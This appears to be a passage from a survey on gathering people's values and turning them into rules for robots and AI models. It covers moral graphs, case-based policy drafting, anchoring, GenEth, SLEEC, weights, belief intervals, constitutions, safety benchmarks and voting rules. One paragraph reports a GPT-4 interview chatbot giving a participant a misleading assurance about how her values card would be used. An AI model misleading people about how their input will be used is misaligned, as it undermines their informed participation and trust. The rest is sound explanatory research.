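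They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice and considers part of living well. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second is a value in this sense. Values defined this way are much more specific than a word like "honesty", which could mean admitting the limits of one's evidence or taking care that nobody misunderstands.

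The researchers built their *moral graph*, a network of values, as follows:

1. Participants chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one was about the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
2. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked each participant what the answer should take into account. If they replied with a slogan or a rule, it asked about their own experiences or people they admired, to find out what lay behind it.
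3. The software summarised the result on a *values card*, with a title and a list of things to pay attention to.
4. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one card's value to another's. Participants read three and said whether the person had become wiser.
5. If most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second and labelled it with the context.

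One value counts as "wiser" than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second there, because the first clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it with something else. For example, participants agreed that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser about motivating a child.

The researchers used PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, to find the winning values. A card gets a high score if arrows lead to it from other cards with high scores. Suppose three elevator cards, "Deliver on time", "Be polite" and "First come, first served", each have an arrow to "Be fair to everyone affected", which has a single arrow to "Find out who would suffer most from waiting". The fairness card has three incoming arrows and the last card has one. With PageRank's usual settings, the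 last card still wins, with 38% of the total score against 34% for fairness, because it receives most of the fairness card's score. The other three cards get about 9% each.

This lets a minority's insight rank highly if others recognise it when they see it. In 60 of the conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. These participants most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy", which rose in the PageRank order as more people took part but fell slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. The result is promising, but it rests on one value and a rather loose definition of expertise.

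A single arrow can decide the winner, so it needs strong evidence. The study's 500 participants, who were representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation, produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Each participant judged three stories, giving about 1,500 judgements in total, or at most about 15 per arrow on average. If 12 of 15 people agree that a change made someone wiser, the 95% interval for the share of the population that would agree runs from about 55% to 93%, which suggests a majority but not a consensus.

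Participants liked the process. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, 71% said it had clarified their thinking and 75% had gained substantial respect for people on the other side of politics. When Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants where their value was in the graph, 89% thought its position was fair. The method also got better ratings than two deliberations of 300 people each on Polis, a website where participants vote on one another's statements. But Polis didn't give everyone a personal interview, as this method did, so we can't tell from the comparison whether people liked the graph or the attention. Feeling clearer about one's values also benefits the participant without making the resulting specification any better.

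The stories are a bigger problem, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom and then asked participants whether it was one. Disagreement about direction eliminated only two of the 71 arrows with enough votes to consider. This could mean that Americans agree about wisdom far more than we would expect from their politics, or that GPT-4 writes persuasive stories. To find out, researchers could prepare equally good stories in both directions and randomly show each participant one of them. If most people agreed with whichever story they read, the arrows would be weak evidence of their values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk of bias and suggest replacing the stories with real ones from users' conversations.

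The researchers also hadn't trained a model on the graph, so participants judged only a process and a diagram. The Meaning Alignment Institute itself expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

### Drafting policies from cases

People can also make a value concrete by arguing about cases and rules together. *PolicyCraft* (2025), by Kuo and colleagues, lets a group propose policies, discuss and vote on specific cases, and use the results to criticise and revise the wording. In the elevator example, someone might propose that a robot with urgent mail may ask people to leave. If another participant adds a case with a man on crutches, and most of the group votes against asking him to leave, the rule needs an exception. Participants can change the cases, the policy and the categories it uses.

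The researchers tried the system in two university courses, where students drafted class policies. Students who used it reached greater consensus and wrote policies with more support than those whose software didn't guide them in using cases. This is encouraging, especially because the students were writing rules for themselves. A delivery robot is a harder test because many of the people it encounters will never have heard of the discussion about its rules.

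*Policy Projector* (Lam, Hohman and colleagues, 2024) displays an AI model's outputs as a map. Users mark out regions such as "violence" and write if-then rules for them. The map could help a group notice kinds of cases it has overlooked, but the researchers tested it with 12 AI safety experts, so the study does not show whether lay people can use it.

### Who supplies the building blocks

All these methods rely on materials that somebody prepared. If the researchers write the eight principles, participants who arrange them may only be refining the researchers' ethics.

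One of the interviews for the moral graph shows how much the format of an answer matters. A Christian participant answered the question about abortion by saying it would be murder. After several questions, the chatbot gave her a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians, but said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. She refused again, then agreed on the condition that it apply "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

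Its assurance was misleading, because the project's purpose was to combine people's values into guidance for a shared model. It also couldn't record the prohibition she had started with, because a values card lists only things to pay attention to. The researchers treat such statements as slogans or rules with a deeper value behind them, and they may often be right. But some people sincerely believe that certain acts are forbidden, and a format that converts every prohibition into a consideration is biased against their view. Losing the prohibitions is also a practical problem, because a robot's specification needs constraints too.

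The simplest reply for designers is to provide blank cards and an option to reject the whole set. This is easy, but someone who has just read eight printed principles may struggle to think of a ninth. A stronger reply is to start with an open round and make the building blocks from what people say. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers to keep a diary of occasions when an AI assistant's response didn't fit the situation. In three-hour workshops, the participants then named the values at risk and designed ways to intervene. The organisers supplied images and interface elements such as buttons and sliders, but some participants proposed not using the AI at all. Prepared materials don't have to confine people if the discussion lets them set those materials aside.

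Designers can also measure how much the materials influence participants. Suppose half the groups in a workshop receive a privacy card and the other half have to write their own if they want one. If 80% of the first half and 20% of the second include privacy in their final specification (illustrative figures), the card accounts for the difference of 60 percentage points. Designers could then report that people endorse privacy when someone suggests it, which is a weaker finding than people raising it themselves.

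Some restrictions will remain, because a robot can only follow rules about things it can detect. Participants should know these restrictions before they start. Even people who supply a system's components don't necessarily control how those components are used. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* calls for many people to contribute models to a shared AI system, but stresses that its own system was assembled and operated centrally.

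### When early ideas steer later ones

Participants can also restrict one another. If each person sees what earlier people proposed, the first proposals may attract support simply because they came first. Psychologists call this pull towards a starting point *anchoring*.

The most detailed example is *A Collaborative Crowdsourcing Method for Designing External Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (Cumbal, Göransson and colleagues, 2026). It concerns how a self-driving vehicle should show pedestrians that it has noticed them, which is a question of communication rather than ethics. Over four rounds, 67 people sketched designs after looking at a tree of earlier ideas. Between rounds, the researchers grouped similar sketches into concepts, and an expert, also a co-author of the paper, rated how effective and feasible each concept was. The next participants saw the concepts with the ratings and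 comments.

The crowd produced ideas that a survey would probably have missed, including a robot driver who gets out to reassure pedestrians and a "wall of light" that shows their silhouettes without revealing who they are. The researchers combined some of the most popular suggestions into one design and tested it in videos with 118 people, a kind of test that has no equivalent for an ethical specification. Participants felt safe to cross slightly sooner than with a design from earlier research, and they rated the new design much more highly.

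The crowd's designs show signs of anchoring. In pilot studies, people who saw existing designs mostly copied them, so the researchers began the main study with four general concepts: text, lights, projections and sound. Lights appeared in 69% of proposals in the first round, and in 79%, 93% and 86% in the next three. Few entirely new kinds of signal appeared after the second round. Of the 67 participants, 38 said they had built on earlier contributions or on concepts derived from them. But the crowd may have converged on lights because they are familiar and practical. The study had no group that designed alone, so it can't separate the two explanations.

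A simple model shows how strong the effect of order could be. Suppose 67 people contribute in turn, and each has a 57% chance (38 out of 67) of building on one earlier contribution chosen at random. On average, about 12 of the 67 contributions would trace back to the first, counting itself, and about 1.5 would trace back to the 34th. The first person would have roughly eight times as much influence as someone halfway through, even if their ideas were equally good. The real process differed because participants saw a curated tree, in which the expert's comments could strengthen or weaken the advantage of early contributions.

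The moral graph has a less visible version of this problem. When a participant finished the interview, the software compared their new card with those already in the pool before showing it to them. If it found a match, the participant saw the existing card, which an earlier participant had written, and said how well it represented them. 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well, which suggests that most of the changes were harmless. But people who never see their own card can't notice what the merger removed. Showing both cards side by side would be an easy improvement.

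Building on earlier ideas can be a source of learning as well as bias. Someone who changes their mind after reading about the mail's recipient for the first time has learned something, and preventing that would defeat much of the purpose of working together. Cumbal and colleagues' participants similarly became more interested in privacy after the expert's feedback. Designers can keep this benefit by asking everyone for an independent proposal before showing them anyone else's, and by varying which earlier proposals each person sees.

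To find out whether a crowd is learning or just following the first proposal, designers could run several groups in parallel. At the elevator, one group could start from a proposal to yield, another from a proposal to open a dialogue, and a third with no proposal. If all three arrive at similar rules, the starting point probably didn't matter much. If each group stays close to its first proposal, the designers have three candidate specifications and no good reason to call any of them the crowd's view.

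## Encoding judgements in a form a machine can use

Once people have given their judgements, someone has to turn them into instructions for the robot. Suppose, for illustration, that 62 out of 100 people say the delivery robot may enter the elevator ahead of someone when its task is urgent. A designer could encode this result in at least four ways:

- as a logical rule: "If the task is urgent, the robot may enter";
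- as numerical weights, from which the robot calculates an approval of 0.62;
- as a norm with a degree of certainty, which pairs "the robot may enter" with a range such as 0.39 to 0.76;
- as a written principle, such as "Put urgent deliveries ahead of other people's convenience", which a language model applies to each situation.

| Encoding | What it keeps | What it discards | Who can inspect it |
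|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rules | Exact conditions and exceptions | How many people disagreed | Lay people, if the rules are short; software can check for contradictions |
| Numerical weights | How much each feature changes approval | Reasons and absolute prohibitions | Anyone can see the numbers, but interpreting them takes some statistics |
| Norms with degrees of certainty | The level of support and the amount of evidence | Reasons and the importance of the norm | Mostly specialists |
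| Written principles | Aims and reasons in ordinary words | Exact boundaries and, usually, the level of support | Anyone can read them, but only tests reveal how the model applies them |

### Rules from verdicts and from broad norms

Lay people can build rules from menus, but the best-known methods for producing ethical rules rely on experts. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson presented one of them, GenEth, in 2014. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), GenEth analyses a situation for ethical features, such as possible harm to a patient. Each feature creates a duty to minimise or maximise it. Professional ethicists say which of two actions is right in particular cases, and GenEth searches for a general principle that fits their verdicts, using inductive logic programming, which finds logical rules consistent with a set of examples. *Logic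 Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes the result as a relation, supersedes(A1,A2), meaning that action A1 is preferable to action A2.

At the elevator, for example, the ethicists could score each action from −2 to 2 on two duties, helping the recipient of the mail and being considerate to the person waiting. They would then subtract the scores for yielding from the scores for entering.

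| Case | Difference for the recipient | Difference for the person waiting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mail, empty-handed person | +1 | −2 | Yield |
| Urgent mail, empty-handed person | +3 | −2 | Enter |

A principle that always favoured entering would fit the urgent case but not the ordinary one. The smallest change that fits both is to favour entering only when it is at least 2 points better for the recipient. The principle doesn't limit the cost to the person waiting, because these two cases give no reason to. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes GenEth's principles as lists of integer lists. Each inner list holds one set of minimum differences that is enough to make an action preferable.

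The principle is easy to inspect because GenEth can report how two options compared on each feature and cite the principle used to choose between them. Someone who dislikes the outcome can then see which score to dispute. But much of the ethical judgement has already gone into the scores. If the ethicists had rated the benefit of ordinary mail one point higher, the same verdicts would have produced a stricter principle.

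GenEth's search would work equally well with verdicts from lay people, but people in a crowd contradict one another. If 62 people prefer entering and 38 prefer yielding in the same state, no principle can fit all 100 answers. Someone would have to reduce them to a single verdict before running GenEth, which would discard the 38 objections.

The other expert method starts with broad norms and works down to rules. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes a process in which developers identify relevant norms, from sources such as human rights documents and professional codes, and translate them into concrete requirements. They validate the requirements, build them into the system, and verify that it meets them before they release it. An elevator rule might develop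 like this:

1. The team turns "Respect other people" into "When someone is waiting for the elevator, the robot lets them go first."
2. Someone points out that the robot may be carrying urgent mail. The team adds "unless the mail is urgent, in which case the robot asks to go first".
3. Someone else points out that the person may be in trouble. The team adds "unless the person cannot wait, in which case the robot lets them go first and alerts the recipient".
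4. The team looks for more exceptions until nobody can find one that matters, and checks that the robot can detect every condition.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls the "unless" parts of the rules hedge clauses and explains that they give a principle such as autonomy or privacy more or less priority depending on the context. The rules govern how the robot responds to particular conditions while it pursues its goals, but they don't set those goals.

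A rule with several "unless" clauses can be ambiguous. In the elevator rule, the last exception might apply only to urgent mail or to all mail, in which case the robot would alert people about delays to their junk mail. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives SLEEC rules a precise logical form, so the team must choose one reading. This form also lets robots reason about the rules with standard tools such as SAT solvers, which search for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a formula.

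That work describes SLEEC rules as coming from philosophers, ethicists, lawyers, domain experts and other professionals. Lawyers are useful for the legal norms, but noticing that someone at an elevator may be unable to wait takes imagination and experience more than professional training. So a crowd could probably suggest many of the exceptions, and experts could then check the wording.

A word like "urgent" is hard to express as a yes-or-no condition. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes expressing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. Suppose "the mail is urgent" is true to degree 0.7 and "the person cannot wait" to degree 0.6. With a common way of combining fuzzy statements, "urgent and able to wait" gets the lower of 0.7 and 0.4, which is 0.4. "Not urgent or unable to wait" gets the higher of 0.3 and 0.6, which is 0.6, so the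 robot yields. This avoids a sudden change in behaviour when a deadline moves by one minute, but someone still has to decide what makes a delivery 0.7 urgent. The 0.7 is a degree of urgency, but many readers of the specification would mistake it for a 70% chance that the mail is urgent.

### Weights and the 0.5 threshold

Weights can record how divided people are. Suppose researchers ask many people whether the robot may enter ahead of the person waiting, in states that differ in urgency and in whether the person uses a wheelchair. They then fit a formula for the chance that a respondent approves:

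chance of approval = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = −1 + 1.5(urgent) − 2(wheelchair)

Here "urgent" is 1 for an urgent task and 0 otherwise, "wheelchair" is coded the same way, and e is about 2.718. The weights are illustrative. In a real project, software would choose the weights that make people's answers most probable, a method called logistic regression.

| State | z | Chance of approval | May the robot enter, if 0.5 counts as permission? |
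|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task, no wheelchair | −1 | 0.27 | No |
| Ordinary task, wheelchair | −3 | 0.05 | No |
| Urgent task, no wheelchair | 0.5 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Urgent task, wheelchair | −1.5 | 0.18 | No |

The wheelchair always has a weight of −2, but it lowers approval by 44 percentage points when the task is urgent and by only 22 when it isn't, because the formula flattens out near 0 and 1.

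If the robot uses 0.5 as the threshold for permission, it enters only when the task is urgent and the person doesn't use a wheelchair. The threshold reduces the formula to a logical rule and discards most of its information. Any weight for urgency between 1 and 3 would produce the same behaviour, and an approval of 0.99 would count for no more than 0.62. The estimate may also be too uncertain to justify permission. If only 50 people had judged the urgent state and 62% had approved, the 95% interval would run from about 49% to 76%.

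Choosing 0.5 as the threshold is a moral decision. It makes sense if entering against someone's judgement is as bad as holding back when they would have approved. If entering wrongly is c times as bad, the robot should enter only when the chance of approval is above c/(c + 1). For c = 3 the threshold is 0.75, and with these weights the robot would never go first. An engineer who sets the threshold without asking anyone can therefore overrule the respondents whose data the robot uses.

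A designer could also let chance decide instead of using a threshold. "Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence" mentions suggestions that machines should settle ethical dilemmas at random. Over time, a robot that entered on 62% of urgent trips would reflect the split in opinion. But it would also push ahead of 18% of the wheelchair users it met on such trips, and it couldn't explain to any of them why it had yielded to the others.

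Weights can't express a prohibition that holds whatever else is true. If a designer adds a feature with a weight of 3, approval for a robot on an urgent task entering ahead of a wheelchair user rises from 0.18 to 0.82. A separate constraint is needed to encode the belief that the robot must never do this.

### Norms with a range of certainty

An approval score of 0.5 could come from two people or two thousand. The computer scientists Vasanth Sarathy and Matthias Scheutz, the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues have developed an encoding that records the level of support separately from the amount of evidence. In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) collected norms from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for eight everyday scenes, including a library, a jogging path and a boardroom, each shown as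 a still photograph.

In the first experiment, 100 people each looked at four photographs. They had 60 seconds per photograph to type what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there, depending on their group. In the second, 360 people saw the same photographs and judged 14 actions for each. Seven were the most common answers for that scene, and the other seven were common answers for other scenes.

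Only 32% of the people who listed permitted actions for the library mentioned using computers, but when the researchers asked about it directly, 95% said it was allowed. A designer who measured support by counting mentions would badly underestimate how widely people accept such actions.

Sarathy and colleagues emphasise how much norms depend on context. Of the 56 permitted actions that people mentioned most often across the eight scenes, only five came up for more than one scene. But people accepted 66.1% of the permitted actions taken from other scenes, so context influenced which actions people thought of more than which ones they would allow. The researchers asked what "you" may do, and people might answer differently about a robot.

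In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle turn such answers into norms like "In the library, talking is permissible", each with a belief interval. The lower end, called belief, is the share of the evidence that supports the norm. The upper end, called plausibility, is 1 minus the share that supports its opposite. If half the evidence supports the norm, a fifth supports its opposite and the rest is undecided, the interval runs from 0.5 to 0.8.

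Before it has any data, the program gives every norm an interval from 0 to 1. Each answer then moves both ends:

new value = p₁ × old value + p₂ × answer

A "yes" counts as 1, a "no" counts as 0, and p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. If p₂ is 0.1, a "yes" changes the interval to 0.1–1, and a "no" after that changes it to 0.09–0.9. The table shows some of the published results for the library.

| Action | People who called it permitted | Belief interval |
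|---|---|---|
| Reading | 100% | 0.63 to 1.00 |
| Walking | 91% | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| Talking | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 |
| Drinking | No data | 0 to 1 |

The row for drinking shows the main advantage of this encoding. Logistic regression would give a number even for a state that nobody had judged, whereas this encoding gives an interval from 0 to 1, so the designer knows to ask someone. A robot could act when the whole interval is above 0.5, refrain when it is all below, and otherwise ask a person. Under this rule, it would read in the library but ask before talking.

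The width of the interval depends only on how many answers there are and how much weight each gets, because every answer shrinks the interval by the same proportion, whatever the answer is. Sarathy and colleagues write that the remaining uncertainty reflects imperfect agreement among respondents, but the intervals for reading and talking are equally wide, although everyone agreed about one and people were split about the other. The published widths, all between 0.36 and 0.38, are what one would expect from 30 answers with a weight of one-thirtieth each. If designers always set the weight to one divided by the number of respondents, even 3,000 answers would leave the interval about as wide. For example, 62 approvals out of 100, with a weight of one-hundredth each, give an interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.76.

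A narrow interval can also be wrong. The researchers simulated a robot moving from the library into a boardroom, where talking is fine, while unsure which room it was in. The robot counted some observations from the boardroom as evidence about the library and ended with an interval of 0.57 to 0.78 for talking in the library. The true share, 0.42, is well below that range. The interval narrowed because the robot had counted more observations, even though some came from the wrong room.

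A later version runs on Pepper, a humanoid robot that asks people yes-or-no questions about what it may do. According to *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), the first answer sets both ends of the interval to 1 or both to 0. The interval therefore represents complete certainty after only one person has answered, which removes much of the reason for using intervals.

### Written constitutions

Language models allow judgements to stay in ordinary words. The designer writes a list of principles, often called a *constitution*, and a model uses it to assess whether an action is acceptable. The values in a moral graph could serve as such principles. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, used AI models to write the constitutions and introduced a safety test called the ASIMOV Benchmark.

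AI models used images of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries to produce about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, some of them dangerous for a robot to follow. Models also wrote general rules from such material, and an automatic amending process added nuances to them, much as a SLEEC team adds "unless" clauses.

The researchers tested each constitution by giving it to a model, having the model judge whether actions were desirable, and comparing its answers with human labels. With the best generated constitution, the model's answers matched the labels 84.3% of the time, more often than with constitutions written by people or with no constitution.

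Even with that constitution, the model's answers differed from the labels about one time in six. The generated constitutions may also have had an advantage over the human-written ones because they came from the same kind of material as the test.

People also had a smaller role than in the elevator survey, where their rankings decided what the robot did. Here they supplied the labels, while AI models wrote the rules and the questions. A high score therefore shows agreement with the people who gave the labels, who may not think like the people a robot will meet.

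Sermanet and colleagues argue that constitutions are an ideal way to govern robots because people can read and change them. A tenant could indeed understand "Do not block someone who needs medical help" far more easily than a belief interval. But readers can't tell from a principle how a model will apply it, or whether the model will follow it at all.

ASIMOV-2.0, the next version of the benchmark, gives some evidence on this, although it tests knowledge of physical safety instead of constitutions. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models written limits such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could handle safely. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They did much better with text alone. Given written descriptions of accidents, the three best models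 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. But the best model was only 74% accurate at judging how an action would change the risk. A robot with an excellent constitution may therefore still fail because it misjudges whether a box is too heavy to lift.

Jindal and colleagues had five people rate each written scenario and video, and dropped those where the raters didn't agree enough. This makes sense for a test of physical facts, but a high score therefore can't show how a model handles moral disagreement.

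Those results are for models from September 2025. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced another successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a benchmark that tests whether a model can enforce safety constraints, monitor its surroundings, judge what is physically possible and ask a human for clarification, which is particularly useful when a robot's principles are vague.

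Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that tests of rule following and yes-or-no judgements don't show whether a model understands hazards. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about a longer sequence. The best model they compared, Claude Opus 5.5, made completely correct decisions in 56.1% of the single-moment tasks and 61.5% of the longer ones. Because the benchmark differs from ASIMOV, these figures don't show whether models have improved, but they suggest that a written constitution shouldn't be a robot's only safeguard.

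### Urgent medicine and a person who cannot wait

Suppose the robot is carrying medicine that a patient upstairs needs urgently. A man at the elevator is bleeding and trying to reach the emergency department. He isn't using a wheelchair, but he and the robot still can't share the elevator.

The simple rule "If the task is urgent, the robot may enter" and the principle from the GenEth example both let the robot leave him behind. Entering might be 4 points better for the patient and 4 points worse for the man, and the GenEth principle sets no limit on the harm to the person waiting. If ethicists judged this case and preferred yielding, the program could add the condition that entering must be no more than 3 points worse for that person. The SLEEC rule already has the right exception, so if the robot can recognise that the man needs help, it yields and alerts the recipient.

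Logical rules also let designers check for conflicts in advance. Suppose one expert has written "Urgent medicine takes the next elevator" and another has written "People who cannot wait go first". A solver can detect that both conditions may hold at once before the robot encounters such a case, but it can't determine which rule should take priority.

The weights give an approval of 0.62, as they would for any urgent task and any person without a wheelchair, so the robot enters. If new answers gave medicine a weight of 1 and being unable to wait a weight of −2, approval would fall to 0.38 and the robot would yield. If the second weight were −1 instead, approval would be 0.62 again and the robot would enter. How the robot treats the man may therefore depend on a modest difference in a weight that researchers estimated from other cases.

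With belief intervals, the robot would give this state an interval of 0 to 1, because nobody had judged it, and would ask for help. This accurately reflects the lack of evidence, but the man and the patient both need an answer quickly. Evidence about the separate norms wouldn't settle the matter, because certainty about a norm doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. People might be almost certain that a robot must not play music in a hospital corridor and less certain that it must make way for an injured man, even though the second norm is much more important.

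A language model with the principles "Deliver urgent medicine without delay" and "Give way to people who need medical help" also faces a conflict, because neither principle has priority. But it may be able to find out how long the patient can wait, or ask a nurse to carry the medicine upstairs. Neither option was among the four behaviours in the original survey. The model might also decide that medicine sounds more serious and leave the man behind, and a small change in the wording of the principles could change its decision. Designers would have to test many versions of the case to find out how the model behaves.

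Combining these methods would probably work best. A logical constraint could forbid the robot to enter ahead of anyone who needs emergency care, and a language model could then look for the fastest alternative way to deliver the medicine. Belief intervals would show the designers which cases nobody had judged, so the designers could ask people about those cases before the robot had to decide.

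## Combining judgements that conflict

When many people judge the same elevator case, some will disagree, but the robot can take only one action. The best way to combine their judgements into one decision depends on why they disagree.

Some differences come from *error*, as when people overlook the word "urgent" or click the wrong button. Others come from *disagreement*, where people understand the case in the same way but reach different verdicts. Suppose 62 of 100 people say that the robot may enter with urgent mail and 38 say that it may not. If the 38 thought the mail was ordinary, most of them would probably change their answer when corrected. If they understood the case, a robot that follows the majority will act against their considered view.

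Majority voting reduces error when a question has a correct answer, each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters' mistakes are independent. Under these conditions, according to the Condorcet jury theorem, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each person has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote among 25 people is right about 85% of the time, and one among 101 people about 98%. But if each person has only a 45% chance, a majority vote among 101 people is right about 16% of the time. A larger group doesn't correct for a misleading drawing either, because the drawing gives everyone the same wrong idea.

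This argument gives little reason to settle a moral disagreement by majority vote, unless there is a correct moral answer that most people tend to find. A majority vote may still be a fair way to decide, but the 38 people who lose have a complaint that they wouldn't have if they had only misread the case.

Genuine disagreement seems to be common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences used to train AI models. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and annotation error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether the labels in a task are consistent with one shared truth or reflect stable differences between people. A simpler check for the elevator survey is to ask respondents what the robot was carrying, correct those who got it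 wrong, and let them answer again.

### One vote, three winners

Different voting rules can produce different results from the same votes, even when nobody has made a mistake. In this illustrative vote, 100 people rank three behaviours for a robot with urgent mail: entering first, asking whether the person is in a hurry, and yielding.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
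| 40 | Enter | Ask | Yield |
| 35 | Yield | Ask | Enter |
| 25 | Ask | Yield | Enter |

Plurality voting counts only first choices, so entering wins with 40 votes, although the other 60 people rank it last. A runoff eliminates asking, which has the fewest first choices. Its 25 votes then go to yielding, which wins by 60 to 40.

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Asking gets 125 points, yielding 95 and entering 80. Asking also beats entering by 60 to 40 and yielding by 65 to 35 in pairwise contests. The same 100 rankings can therefore lead to three different robot behaviours, depending on the rule used to combine them.

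Asking is probably the best choice here, since nobody ranks it last and a majority prefers it to each alternative. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, repeat the classic criticism that the Borda count can favour bland options over those that attract both strong support and strong opposition. Asking may be popular partly because it postpones the decision.

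The Borda result also depends on how many versions of each option are on the list. Suppose someone adds "enter with an apology" and "enter with a chime", and everyone ranks them just below plain entering. With five options, a first place is worth four points and a last place none. Entering now gets 280 points and asking 245, so entering wins, although nobody has changed how they rank the original three behaviours. Participants in a co-creation workshop could accidentally cause this by suggesting variations on their favourite idea.

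Halpern and colleagues describe the same problem in training chatbots, which can produce many paraphrases of one answer. One remedy is to give less weight to options that closely resemble others on the list. Someone then has to decide how similar two options must be before their weight is reduced. For robot behaviours this is partly a moral question, because people might disagree about how much difference an apology makes.

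### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that problems of this kind can't be avoided entirely. His theorem is about rules that turn any combination of people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. No such rule can always meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
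- There is no dictator, meaning nobody whose preferences always decide the result.

The Borda count breaks the second condition. If the 40 supporters of entering moved the apology and the chime to the bottom of their lists, asking would beat entering by 325 points to 280, even though nobody had changed their mind about which of the two is better.

Pairwise majority voting meets all three conditions but sometimes fails to produce a ranking. Suppose the 35 people who want the robot to yield dislike being spoken to by machines, so they rank entering second and asking third. Then 75 people prefer entering to asking, 65 prefer asking to yielding, and 60 prefer yielding to entering, so whatever the robot does, a majority would prefer something else.

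Arrow's theorem doesn't mean every vote ends like this. In the original vote, the behaviours lie on a line from deferential to assertive (yield, ask, enter). Each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. When all rankings have this pattern, pairwise majorities can't form a cycle, so designers could check for it before worrying about Arrow's theorem.

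The theorem also applies only to rankings. It does not apply if people say separately whether each action is acceptable and a designer counts the approvals. It does not apply to numerical ratings either, but adding them up assumes that one person's four out of five means the same as another's.

A robot may need only a winning action, not a full ranking, but a related result by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that even then people can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. This is true of any rule that doesn't use chance, has at least three possible winners and doesn't let one person always decide.

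Designers who are willing to let chance decide can break a cycle with a *maximal lottery*, which assigns probabilities to the options so that no alternative has majority support against it on average. In the cyclic vote, the robot would yield 50% of the time, enter 30% and ask 20%. Halpern and colleagues point out that the result of such a lottery still shows the unresolved conflict.

### A model for every voter

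A self-driving car can't hold a vote in the seconds before a crash. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, let models of the voters decide instead. Using Moral Machine data on about 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors, they built a system in four steps:

1. They described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls or male athletes who would die and whether they were crossing legally.
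2. For each visitor, software estimated a weight for every feature. An outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, plus some random variation because people aren't perfectly consistent.
3. They averaged the weights of all the visitors.
4. When a dilemma arises, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and chooses the highest.

The car would use the system only if it couldn't avoid the dilemma by technical means and the law didn't settle the matter.

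The averaging step has a mathematical guarantee if one model describes the whole population, giving each option an average score plus random variation that is independent and equally large for every option. The option with the highest average score then wins, or ties for first place, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Plurality and the Borda count both meet these conditions, so the car's designers don't have to choose between them.

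The proof relies on the fact that if option A has a higher average score than option B, any ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. A rule that picked B and left out A would therefore have to give B an advantage unrelated to the rankings or count support for A against it. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, under the Borda count, removing losing options from such a model doesn't change the winner, so variants like the apology and the chime aren't a problem.

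The elevator vote violates the assumption. If asking had a higher average score than entering, at least as many people would rank "ask, enter, yield" as "enter, ask, yield", but nobody gave the first ranking and 40 people gave the second. Entering can't have the higher score either, because 35 people ranked "yield, ask, enter" and nobody ranked "yield, enter, ask". No single model of this kind describes these 100 people. Voting rules are therefore guaranteed to agree about an averaged population, but they may still disagree about the real one.

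The researchers tested how much averaging loses by comparing the system's choices with a Borda count based on the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This agreement is high, but both rely on the same estimated models, and visitors made only about 14 choices each, too few to estimate 23 weights reliably. In a simulation with ten features, models based on 30 choices per voter led to the right winner 84.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for models based on 100 choices.

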